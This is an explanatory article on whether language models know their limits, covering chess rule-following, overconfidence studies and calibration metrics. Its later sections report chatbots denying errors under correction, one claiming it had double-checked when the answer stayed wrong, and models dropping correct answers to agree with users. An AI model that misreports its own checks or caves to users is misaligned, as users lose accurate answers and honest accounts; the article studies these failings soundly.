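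Models have more chances to fail when they play whole games. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play 30 games each as Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could view the board, get a list of the legal moves, or make a move. It forfeited the game if it gave three invalid replies in a row or used ten exchanges without moving. Models without special training in reasoning forfeited 71.9% of their games on average, and reasoning models forfeited 24.4%.

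These forfeits combine illegal moves with badly formatted replies, so they overstate how often the models broke the rules of chess. A model that never forfeits can still play badly. GPT-4o didn't forfeit once, but it won only one game, lost two and drew 27 against an opponent with no plan. OpenAI's o3, with a medium amount of reasoning, won all 30.

Kolasani and colleagues also changed how the models got the list of legal moves. The scores below run from 0 to 100, where 50 means as many wins as losses.

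| Access to the legal moves | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| On request (standard) | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| None | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Grok 3 Mini evidently needed the list. o4-mini did better both when the list was always in view and when there was no list. Both changes removed the step of asking for the list, so the back-and-forth may have hurt o4-mini more than any difficulty with the rules. With 30 games per setting, the improvement from 73.3 to 86.7 amounts to only four games, so chance could explain some of it.

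### What a list of legal moves can show

A more dramatic result comes from ChessBench, a website run by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield. According to *ChessBench* (2026), a July 2026 summary of the site's figures, giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. The summary concludes that models know how the pieces move but fail to keep track of the board. The blogger jonathan reports in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary after first disputing its thesis.

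A list of legal moves would also help a player who had never learned the rules, so the list alone doesn't show that models know them. GPT-5's 97% on rule questions is better evidence, as are the gains that followed when Wen and colleagues spelled out the position. Together, these results make trouble with the position a more likely cause of illegal moves than a missing rule, at least for strong models. Claude Opus still played an illegal move 27% of the time when given every legal move, which looks like a failure to follow instructions.

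The starting figure of 8% is also far below other measurements. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a separate public leaderboard, versions of Claude Opus playing without reasoning made a legal move on the first attempt 89% to 95% of the time. The leaderboard gives models the position in two forms and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. ChessBench's 8% must therefore reflect much harder conditions, and it is a poor guide to how often Claude Opus breaks the rules in ordinary play.

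The leaderboard's figures from mid-November 2026 include the newest models.

| Model | Reasoning | Moves legal at first attempt | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 99.8% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 98.2% | 11 |
| GPT-5 | medium | 100.0% | 22 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.2% | 54 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | none | 83.5% | 211 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 47.8% | 299 |
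| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | none | 99.6% | 118 |

Small error rates add up over a game. If mistakes were independent, a model with 98.2% legal moves would attempt at least one illegal move in about half of all 40-move games, and a model with 99.5% would do so in about 18%. ChessBench's coherence score, which multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal one, shows a similar pattern for slightly older models. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764, so up to 24% of its games could have contained one.

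The ChessBench summary also claims, without data, that no competent human plays illegal moves of this kind. People do make illegal moves in tournaments, which is why the FIDE laws include penalties for them. Still, one illegal attempt in every two games would be remarkable for an adult who had learned the game and had enough time.

On the leaderboard, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation, played legal moves 99.6% of the time. The chat version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did so less than half the time. The later chat models that did worse than Instruct had presumably seen plenty of games too, so training a model to chat may make some of its knowledge of chess harder to use.

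### Atomic chess

Ordinary chess can't show whether a model is applying the rules or repeating familiar play, because the model's training text contains so many games. In a 2025 tournament between chatbots, most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, and almost all of them began with the Sicilian Defence. The Spectator's *llm chess* suggests that the models opened sensibly because they were repeating what people had written, and that serious errors appeared only later.

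One remedy is to change the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess and asked models whether short openings were legal. Half of the 400 openings were legal only with the usual set-up, and the other half only with the swapped one. Before scoring a model, the researchers asked it where each knight and bishop now started, to distinguish models that had missed the change from those that knew of it but failed to apply it.

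Atomic chess uses the ordinary board, pieces and notation, but every capture sets off an explosion that destroys the capturing piece and pieces on the neighbouring squares. Taking an undefended pawn with the queen, which wins a pawn in ordinary chess, therefore loses the queen.

Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. The models' moves lowered the player's estimated chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary rules in the same positions. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

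The models' performance collapsed when the researchers removed the rule from the prompt, so they had been using it. Yet a model would often work out that a capture led to disaster under atomic rules and then play that capture. Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, call this "unpropagated refutation" and found it was the main way the models failed to combine the pieces of their analysis. Some of GPT-5's wrong answers in ChessQA were similar: it analysed the position soundly and then gave another move. In both cases, a reader who followed the reasoning could catch an error that isn't visible in the final answer alone.

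Co and Konuganti take the result as a sign that models memorise whole habits of play, which then override a rule in the prompt. But the researchers deliberately selected unfavourable positions, and the effect was no longer visible when they dropped that filter. The models therefore handled the atomic rule tolerably well unless it conflicted with ordinary chess instincts. No human players took the test. A strong chess player new to atomic chess would surely also play familiar captures out of habit, but probably not right after calculating that they lose.

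### A chess model that follows rules it cannot state

Some models show the reverse pattern, applying rules they can't state. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* describes a network of 270 million weights, with the same basic design as a language model, that was trained to imitate moves from human games of ordinary chess. It was given no rulebook, and it can't explain the rules because it only chooses moves. When tested on positions and variants that weren't in its training data, it almost always produced legal moves, which suggests that it had learned the rules in a general form and hadn't just memorised familiar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a similar experiment with four kinds of unfamiliar board.

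The comparison with atomic chess is inexact because the chess network mainly had to apply what it had learned to new positions, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to follow a sentence in the prompt instead of what they had learned. The chess network does show that a network can learn rules from examples and apply them reliably without putting them into words. It was weaker at strategy, choosing good moves in many unfamiliar puzzles but falling short of chess programs that search ahead. It learned how the pieces move before it learned which moves are good.

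## Models that deny their ignorance when asked or challenged

When a model denies its ignorance, it makes a false claim about itself, in addition to any wrong answer it gives. Researchers have tested models for such denials before a task, after it, and when someone disputes the model's answer.

### Before the task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks and, in a separate run, had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most still predicted better than chance which tasks they could solve. More capable models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability rose. The researchers switched off reasoning in the newer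 models, which could otherwise have solved a task before estimating their chance of success.

In a second experiment, models could lose money by being overconfident. Each model was offered nine work contracts in a row. For each contract it accepted, it earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. A model with a probability p of success can expect to earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so a contract is worth accepting only if p is above one half. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

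The models saw whether they had succeeded after each contract they accepted, yet by the ninth contract every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above one half. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, turning down about half the contracts, and made a profit, but it got no better at predicting which tasks it would fail.

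Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their predictions by less than their success rates fell.

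*Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) compares a model's claims about its own limits with each other. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote tasks they considered feasible for themselves and tasks they considered infeasible for a given reason, such as missing context or a lack of expertise. Each model then received 800 of its own tasks and had to answer each one or declare it infeasible and give a reason. At best, a model's two judgements agreed 80% of the time.

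Kale and Nadadur conclude that models misjudge their capabilities at least 20% of the time, but that figure is better read as a rate of inconsistency. Their measure doesn't check whether a model could do the task, and it counts a disagreement when a model rejects a task both times but for different reasons.

The models reversed themselves in different directions depending on the kind of task. When asked whether a task exceeded their skill or computing ability, they mostly overstated their ability at first and backed down when they had to do the work. When context was missing or instructions were vague, most models did the reverse and answered tasks they had themselves written to be unanswerable. Kale and Nadadur call this "conservatism", because the model's first judgement was the more cautious one. For a user it is closer to a confident error, because the model answers without the information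 it needs.

### After the task

People usually get a better idea of their ability by trying something. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether chatbots do too. Between late 2023 and March 2025, they gave people and chatbots five tasks, using the best version of each chatbot that was free at the time. The chatbots estimated their success fairly well on the two prediction tasks, which covered American football results and Oscar winners. On average, Gemini expected to get 6.13 of nine Oscars right and got 6.13.

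The other three tasks were about things that were already settled. In a drawing game, players had to name what 20 quick sketches showed. A trivia quiz had 22 questions with two possible answers each, and another quiz had 30 such questions about life at an unnamed university, based on data that nobody could look up. Players estimated their score after a short practice round and again at the end, without learning which of their answers in the main round were right. Each cell in the table gives the average number of correct answers, followed in brackets by the estimates from before and after the main round.

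| Players | Drawings (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University quiz (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 (13.1, then 12.9) | 11.5 (11.2, then 9.7) | 15.5 (18.0, then 16.7) |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 (13.2, then 16.1) | 13.8 (17.1, then 17.2) | 16.3 (22.7, then 22.9) |
| Gemini | 0.9 (10.0, then 14.4) | 9.8 (14.8, then 16.5) | 16.7 (17.8, then 20.2) |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 16.2 (14.1, then 15.1) | 19.3 (18.9, then 20.3) |
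| Claude Haiku | not tested | 13.2 (14.8, then 13.7) | 14.1 (18.0, then 17.5) |

In the drawing game, Gemini correctly named fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had named more than 14. ChatGPT did as well as the human players and predicted its score more accurately than they predicted theirs. After the game, however, it raised its estimate by nearly three drawings, while the people lowered theirs.

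Some chatbots' estimates did improve. Claude Haiku's moved closer to its real scores in both quizzes, and Claude Sonnet's did so in the trivia quiz. Bittel nevertheless writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own summary of the study, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. People's final estimate for the trivia quiz was below the 11 correct answers that pure guessing would produce. Across all five tasks, the chatbots' estimates of their totals were closer than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons and further off in seven.

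Cash and colleagues suggest that people remember which questions felt hard, and that chatbots have no such feeling to draw on. The drawing game complicates this explanation, because ChatGPT's confidence ratings for each guess separated its right guesses from its wrong ones nearly as well as people's ratings did. The AUROC, the chance that a random right answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.79 for people. ChatGPT's ratings therefore contained some information about which guesses were wrong, but its estimate of its total score didn't reflect it.

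Longer tasks give a model more evidence about how it is doing. Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix bugs in real software, with up to 70 actions per task, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at the task, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

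*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that confidence instead fell during the task. It fell by similar amounts whether the model went on to succeed or fail, so the drop did little to warn users of failure either.

Asking a chatbot to check its work doesn't reliably help. In an interview for the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the psychologists behind the Carnegie Mellon study, described asking chatbots how to submit a paper to a journal. When he asked for a double check, the chatbot replied that it had done one and was confident, but the information was still wrong. It's unclear whether the chatbot had checked anything, and users can't tell from such a reply.

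### Under correction

In September 2026 a video maker known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". The chatbot said three, and repeated this after spelling out the word, which contains four. After Husk pointed this out repeatedly, it replied "Alright", but when asked whether it now agreed, it said the number was still three. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, also reports that the chatbot presented itself as running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee clarified that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1.

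GPT-Live-1 can pass a question to a stronger model when it determines that the question would benefit from reasoning or a web search, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. It didn't do so for Husk. The handover depends on the weaker model detecting that a question needs the stronger one, and here it treated the matter as settled. Husk asked why a user's objection wouldn't trigger the handover, and the employee conceded that this was a good point. The clip is poor evidence about OpenAI's best models in 2026, but it shows what a user of a leading product could encounter.

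Google's Gemini 3, a highly capable model, made a similar mistake in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, so it rejected the date and accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that Karpathy's attempts to prove the date failed until the model could run a Google search. It then apologised. Gemini 3 changed its answer when it got evidence from a source that it accepted, whereas ChatGPT didn't use the evidence in its own spelling of the word.

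One video and one researcher's anecdote can't show how often models refuse to back down. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset. Each model judged every statement three times in separate conversations, once with a user who claimed to know it was correct, once with a user who claimed to know it was incorrect, and once with a neutral user who claimed not to know. A model counted as standing firm if it gave the two confident users the same verdict.

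All the models except Claude 3.5 Haiku kept their answers more often on statements they had misjudged when the user was neutral than on statements they had judged correctly. Lee and Chowdhary liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who know least are the most certain.

The data don't fully support this comparison. If a model wrongly tells the neutral user that a statement is false, then tells both confident users that it is true, it has corrected its mistake, yet the test counts it as standing firm. The confident users also made their claims before the model answered, so they weren't correcting it. Most of the models were more confident in the neutral conversation about the statements they later stood by. For o3-mini, the difference was about 18 percentage points.

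AssertBench gives clearer evidence of the opposite failure, in which a model abandons a right answer under pressure. When the user wrongly claimed that a true statement was false, o3-mini's accuracy fell by nearly 30% compared with the neutral version. When the user rightly claimed that the statement was true, its accuracy rose by more than 35%, which suggests that much of the gain came from agreeing with the user. So if a chatbot states the en passant rule correctly and a learner wrongly objects, the chatbot may abandon the right answer. This doesn't happen with every model, since Claude 3.5 Haiku became more accurate whether the user's claim was right or wrong.

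Challenging a model's answer doesn't help check it if the model always gives way to a confident user or never does, because its response then doesn't depend on who is right. Asking a neutral question in a new conversation at least removes the hint about which answer the user expects.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate each other on policy questions in 60 three-round contests. After each speech, both models privately bet on their own chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Since one side wins each debate, accurate bets should average 50. The opening bets averaged 72.9 and the closing bets 83.3, even though each model had read most of its opponent's case by then. In 61.7% of the debates, both models claimed at least a 75% chance of winning by the end.

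Prasad and Nguyen call that outcome logically impossible, which is slightly too strong, because neither model had seen the other's final speech when it bet. The high average is harder to explain. Models that debated copies of themselves also became more confident, from 64.1 to 75.2. When told their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50 on average but still rose to 57.1. People overestimate their chances too. College debaters in an earlier study put theirs at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

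### A belief or a habit of tone

The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes two plausible reasons why a model would deny its ignorance. The model may not recognise that its answer is wrong, or it may have some internal sign of doubt but have learned in training to please people with a confident answer. The denial looks the same to a user either way, but the remedies differ. A model that has the doubt needs to learn to express it, while a model without the doubt first needs to get better at recognising its own errors.

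The most direct test of whether models take back their errors is *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025). The researchers asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted, so the model evidently knew enough to spot the mistake. They then put the wrong answer back as the model's reply and let it continue writing.

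The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these errors, depending on the model and the set of questions. Their retractions were usually correct.

Yang and Jia then looked for signs of doubt inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish right from wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions. On the new questions, the probe was poor at predicting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. When they shifted the activity towards "wrong", the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones. Shifting it towards "right" cut retractions to almost none.

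This favours the first explanation for these models. While answering, they represented the false answer as true, so they weren't concealing a doubt, even though they could contradict the answer when asked a different question. The probe may have detected something closer to a readiness to stand by an answer than to a belief, but its training material contained no retractions.

Models also failed to retract wrong answers partly because they tended to stop too soon. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, ended its reply right after the politician's name, or a similar answer, in 74% of cases. When the researchers added the word "is" to make it continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers on that set, up from 26%. On questions about the children of little-known parents, the extra word made no difference.

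Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often stop partway through to correct an error, so the low retraction rates don't apply to most current systems. But Gemini 3, a reasoning model, still reasoned from a mistaken belief in one reported case. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an AI newsletter writer describes asking it to edit a nonfiction draft and reading Google's summary of its reasoning. The model's instructions stated the correct date, in November 2025, but it concluded that it had to treat the text as fiction set in 2025. A habit of sounding sure in front of users can't easily explain this, because the false assumption also guided the model's private planning.

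The debate results support the same conclusion. In one version, each model could see the other's bets, and the bets were almost the same as when they were private. For the opening speeches, they were 63.5 when public and 64.1 when private. If models inflated their confidence to impress an audience, the public bets should have been higher. However, when the private notes accompanying the bets gave a number, it differed from the bet in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the version of the experiment.

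Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on the confidence they state. In the contract experiment, the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities were meaningful. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned down half the contracts while still giving itself a better-than-even chance of success on average. The researchers attribute this to risk aversion. It is also possible that experience had changed the model's decisions more than how it described itself, in which case its stated confidence was partly a habit.

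There is only weak evidence that models have stable beliefs about their own abilities, as distinct from beliefs about particular answers, such as a date or a birthplace. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale had four models write science and engineering problems that they were confident of solving, and confirm that confidence in a separate step. Kale then altered the problems without making them harder, by swapping technical terms for equivalent ones, changing the numbers by about 15% and translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declared 46% of the altered versions infeasible, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each declared 79% infeasible.

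Kale concludes that the models' original confidence came from memorised problems. The experiment can't establish that, because a model might also reject a problem that three rounds of changes had made awkward to read. The scores also don't show whether the models could solve either version, so their mistake may have been rejecting the altered problems. But experts had checked that the altered problems were still solvable and removed those that had become harder, so a model that said it could solve one version and rejected the other was probably wrong about itself at least once.

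## How a model's knowledge of its own limits is measured

Asking a model "are you sure?" is a poor way to check its answer, so researchers ask it hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, obtain a numerical confidence for each reply, and compare that confidence with the model's accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic established this approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked models to judge whether an answer they had just proposed was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) reports moderate agreement between models' self-evaluations and their accuracy.

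### Four ways to put a number on confidence

The probabilities that a language model computes for the next token already give one measure of its confidence. Suppose a multiple-choice question about en passant offers A, "only on the next move", and B, "on any later move". The model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.54, "B" 0.36, and all other tokens 0.10 between them. A researcher ignores the irrelevant tokens and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

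P(A) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

If a model gives the token "A" a 60% probability when answering a multiple-choice question, its confidence in answer A is 60%. Some developers don't release these probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, couldn't get them for OpenAI's o3, or in usable form for DeepSeek's models. The probabilities also stop measuring confidence when a model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer is C", the token "C" is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was weak. In free text, the probabilities apply to particular words, so a model that is sure of a date can look unsure because it might write either "1 May" or "May 1".

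Asking a model to state a probability is simpler and works with any chatbot. Michael and colleagues told models to give each answer option a probability between 0 and 1, and rescaled the probabilities when they didn't add up to 1. For GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, they compared the stated probabilities with the token probabilities. The calibration errors were similar, though the stated probabilities often did slightly better and the token probabilities tended to be higher.

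A model's stated confidence depends partly on how the researcher asks for it. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models from 2024 to answer as an expert or a layman, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The stated confidence changed in line with stereotypes about these groups, while accuracy stayed the same. They propose using separate prompts for the confidence and the answer, so that the model states its confidence before it answers.

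Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without asking for it by measuring output consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer to the same question. If seven of ten replies agree, this method puts its confidence at 70%. When the replies are free text, researchers can group those that mean the same thing and calculate their semantic entropy, which is zero when all the replies agree and grows as they spread more widely over the groups. The chatbot that gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation would have scored high on this measure.

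Asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree would miss an error that the model makes every time. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on newly generated yes-or-no reasoning problems. GPT-4o got about two thirds of them right. When the researchers ran the test five more times, fewer than 2% of its answers changed in each run, so repeated questions would have flagged only a few of its errors. The method also shows little if researchers have switched off most of the randomness in the model's choice of words.

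A trained predictor can detect signs of a likely error that the model doesn't mention in its answers. Researchers record which questions the model gets right, then train a second program, or the model itself, to predict the result on new questions. Some predictors, such as Yang and Jia's probe, use the network's internal activity. But accurate predictions don't prove that the model can recognize what it doesn't know, because a predictor might only learn that the model usually gets questions about obscure people wrong. Yona and colleagues raise the same concern about models that learn to hedge whenever a prompt mentions something rare.

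### Three models that know the same amount

Researchers need a way to score the confidence figures, however they obtain them. Suppose there are N questions. For question i, let cᵢ be the model's confidence in its answer, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example all those between 80% and 90%. In each bin m, with nₘ answers, the researcher takes the gap between the share of right answers, acc(m), and the average confidence, conf(m). The score is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

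ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and result, so 0 is perfect and higher is worse:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC measures discrimination by comparing every right answer with every wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(c of a right answer > c of a wrong answer) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

Three hypothetical models each answer 60 of the same 100 questions correctly. Model A gives a confidence of 60% for every answer. Model B gives 90% for 50 answers, 45 of them correct, and 30% for the other 50, 15 of them correct. Model C gives 95% for every answer.

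| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | always 95% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 30%. In 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750 pairs, the two have equal confidence. Each tie counts as half, which adds 375. The total is 1,950, so the AUROC of B is 1,950 / 2,400, or about 0.81.

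Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. A gives every answer 60% confidence, which doesn't indicate which ones are wrong. C is also right 60% of the time but gives every answer 95% confidence. Anyone who knows C's accuracy can subtract 35 points from its confidence and get the same result as A. No such correction can turn A into B, because A's confidence is the same for every answer.

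The Brier score orders the three models as it does because it combines both properties. A scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the same as someone who knows only that a model is right 60% of the time and gives that figure for every question. C's score is worse by 0.35² ≈ 0.12 because of its calibration error. B's score is better by 0.3² = 0.09 because its two levels of confidence each lie 0.3 from the average.

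Each measure can mislead by itself. ECE doesn't show whether a model is too sure or not sure enough, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, the average confidence minus the accuracy. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within an ECE bin. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If B said 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but a user would trust answers that were mostly wrong.

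### What a model gives up by abstaining

Discrimination determines how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid its wrong ones. If B abstains whenever its confidence is 30%, its errors fall from 40 to 5, and it withholds 15 of its 60 right answers. A and C can only abstain at random, because their confidence never varies. To cut their errors from 40 to 5, they would also have to withhold seven eighths of their right answers.

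Yona and colleagues simulated this trade-off for cutting a well-calibrated model's wrong answers from 25% to 5%. These rates appear to be shares of all the questions asked. If so, a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have to abstain on four questions in five. The figure below for an AUROC of 0.5 is calculated on this basis, and the others come from the study.

| AUROC | Right answers discarded to cut errors from 25% to 5% |
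|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

If the model with an AUROC of 0.71 answered every question, it would get 75 out of 100 right. It withholds 39 of those right answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones, which leaves 36 right and 5 wrong. About one in eight of the answers it gives is still wrong.

Published figures for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues. One study in their review found an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In another, GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Those models are now old, so the range may have changed.

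Two models with the same AUROC can lose different numbers of right answers to reach the same error rate, because AUROC averages over all possible cut-off points and a developer has to pick one. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how many right answers a model keeps at every error rate. The plot also shows whether a new method has improved a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones or only made it abstain more often.

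One proposed way to avoid the trade-off is for the model to hedge instead of abstaining, so that the user gets the 39 right answers, marked as uncertain. The hedges would still fall on both right and wrong answers, at rates limited by the model's AUROC. A user who must act on an answer without checking it gains little from them.

### Hard questions and easy questions

The mix of questions in a test strongly affects whether a model looks overconfident. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions. The models' confidence in their chosen answers averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were right. On two sets of easy questions, one on science and one on reading passages, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school entrance test, where they got 58.6%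 right, and when they had to judge whether a given answer was true or invented.

Sets like these differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. They tell the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess about an 80-year-old man will almost certainly be within 20 years, while a guess about a newborn will almost certainly be off by more than one year.

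The correct probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. Let qᵢ be the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and Sᵢ the chance that the person in question lives to age i. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, its chance of success is:

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for all ages i from k − r to k + r

In this design, each question has a known correct confidence, whereas an ordinary test shows only whether an answer is right or wrong, not how confident the model should have been. The highest possible average accuracy is also known, because even the best guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time.

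At the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their actual chance of success was 9.6%. At the 20-year margin, their confidence was 80.5% and their chance of success was 92.0%. Their confidence rose between the two margins, but by less than their chance of success did. The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
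| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real chance of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and real chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The chat and reasoning models guessed ages about equally well but differed in how well they judged their guesses. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost one point for every point of added difficulty, because its confidence hardly changed as the task got harder. The chat models also rounded like people do, with 91.4% of their figures being multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models.

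Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A question's difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through a rough impression of how hard the question is. Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy, and it ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Much of the nine-point overconfidence across the study thus depends on how many hard questions the researchers included, so a user can't correct for it by subtracting nine points from the model's confidence in every answer.

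*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same tendency in a different set of 12 models. Their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average on a standard set of tasks and by about 42 on a hard set. The gap was larger on the hard set for every model, and Claude went from slightly underconfident to overconfident by about 20 points. For ten of the 12 models, ratings of how much effort a task required gave a better estimate of success on the standard set than stated confidence did. The confidence gaps are averages of positive and negative differences, so overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out.

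People also become overconfident when questions get harder, but they judged their own accuracy far better than the models did on the problems that Sun and colleagues generated. People thought they were right 70% of the time and were right 66% of the time. The five models, all from 2025 or earlier, overestimated their accuracy by between 20% and 60%. People who were only half sure slightly underestimated their accuracy, whereas the models became more overconfident as their stated confidence fell. When one of these models reported low confidence, it was therefore even less likely to be right than it reported.

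Showing users a model's stated confidence may do harm if it is badly calibrated. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their own answers after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose by between 5.6 and 7 points. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, so their overconfidence increased by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their overconfidence increased by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

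The LifeEval study dropped 54 cases in which a model replied with something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because its plan had no rule for scoring them. It also kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable format, which reduced the law school puzzles from 230 to 86. Both choices are reasonable for a study of stated percentages, but they exclude openly unsure replies, which matter a great deal to users and which a good test of self-knowledge should reward.

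### Tests that let a model say "I don't know"

RadLE 2.0, a test of diagnosis from medical scans, accepts "I don't know" as an answer. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists, The Decoder reported in July 2026 in *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each diagnosis came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A correct diagnosis with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

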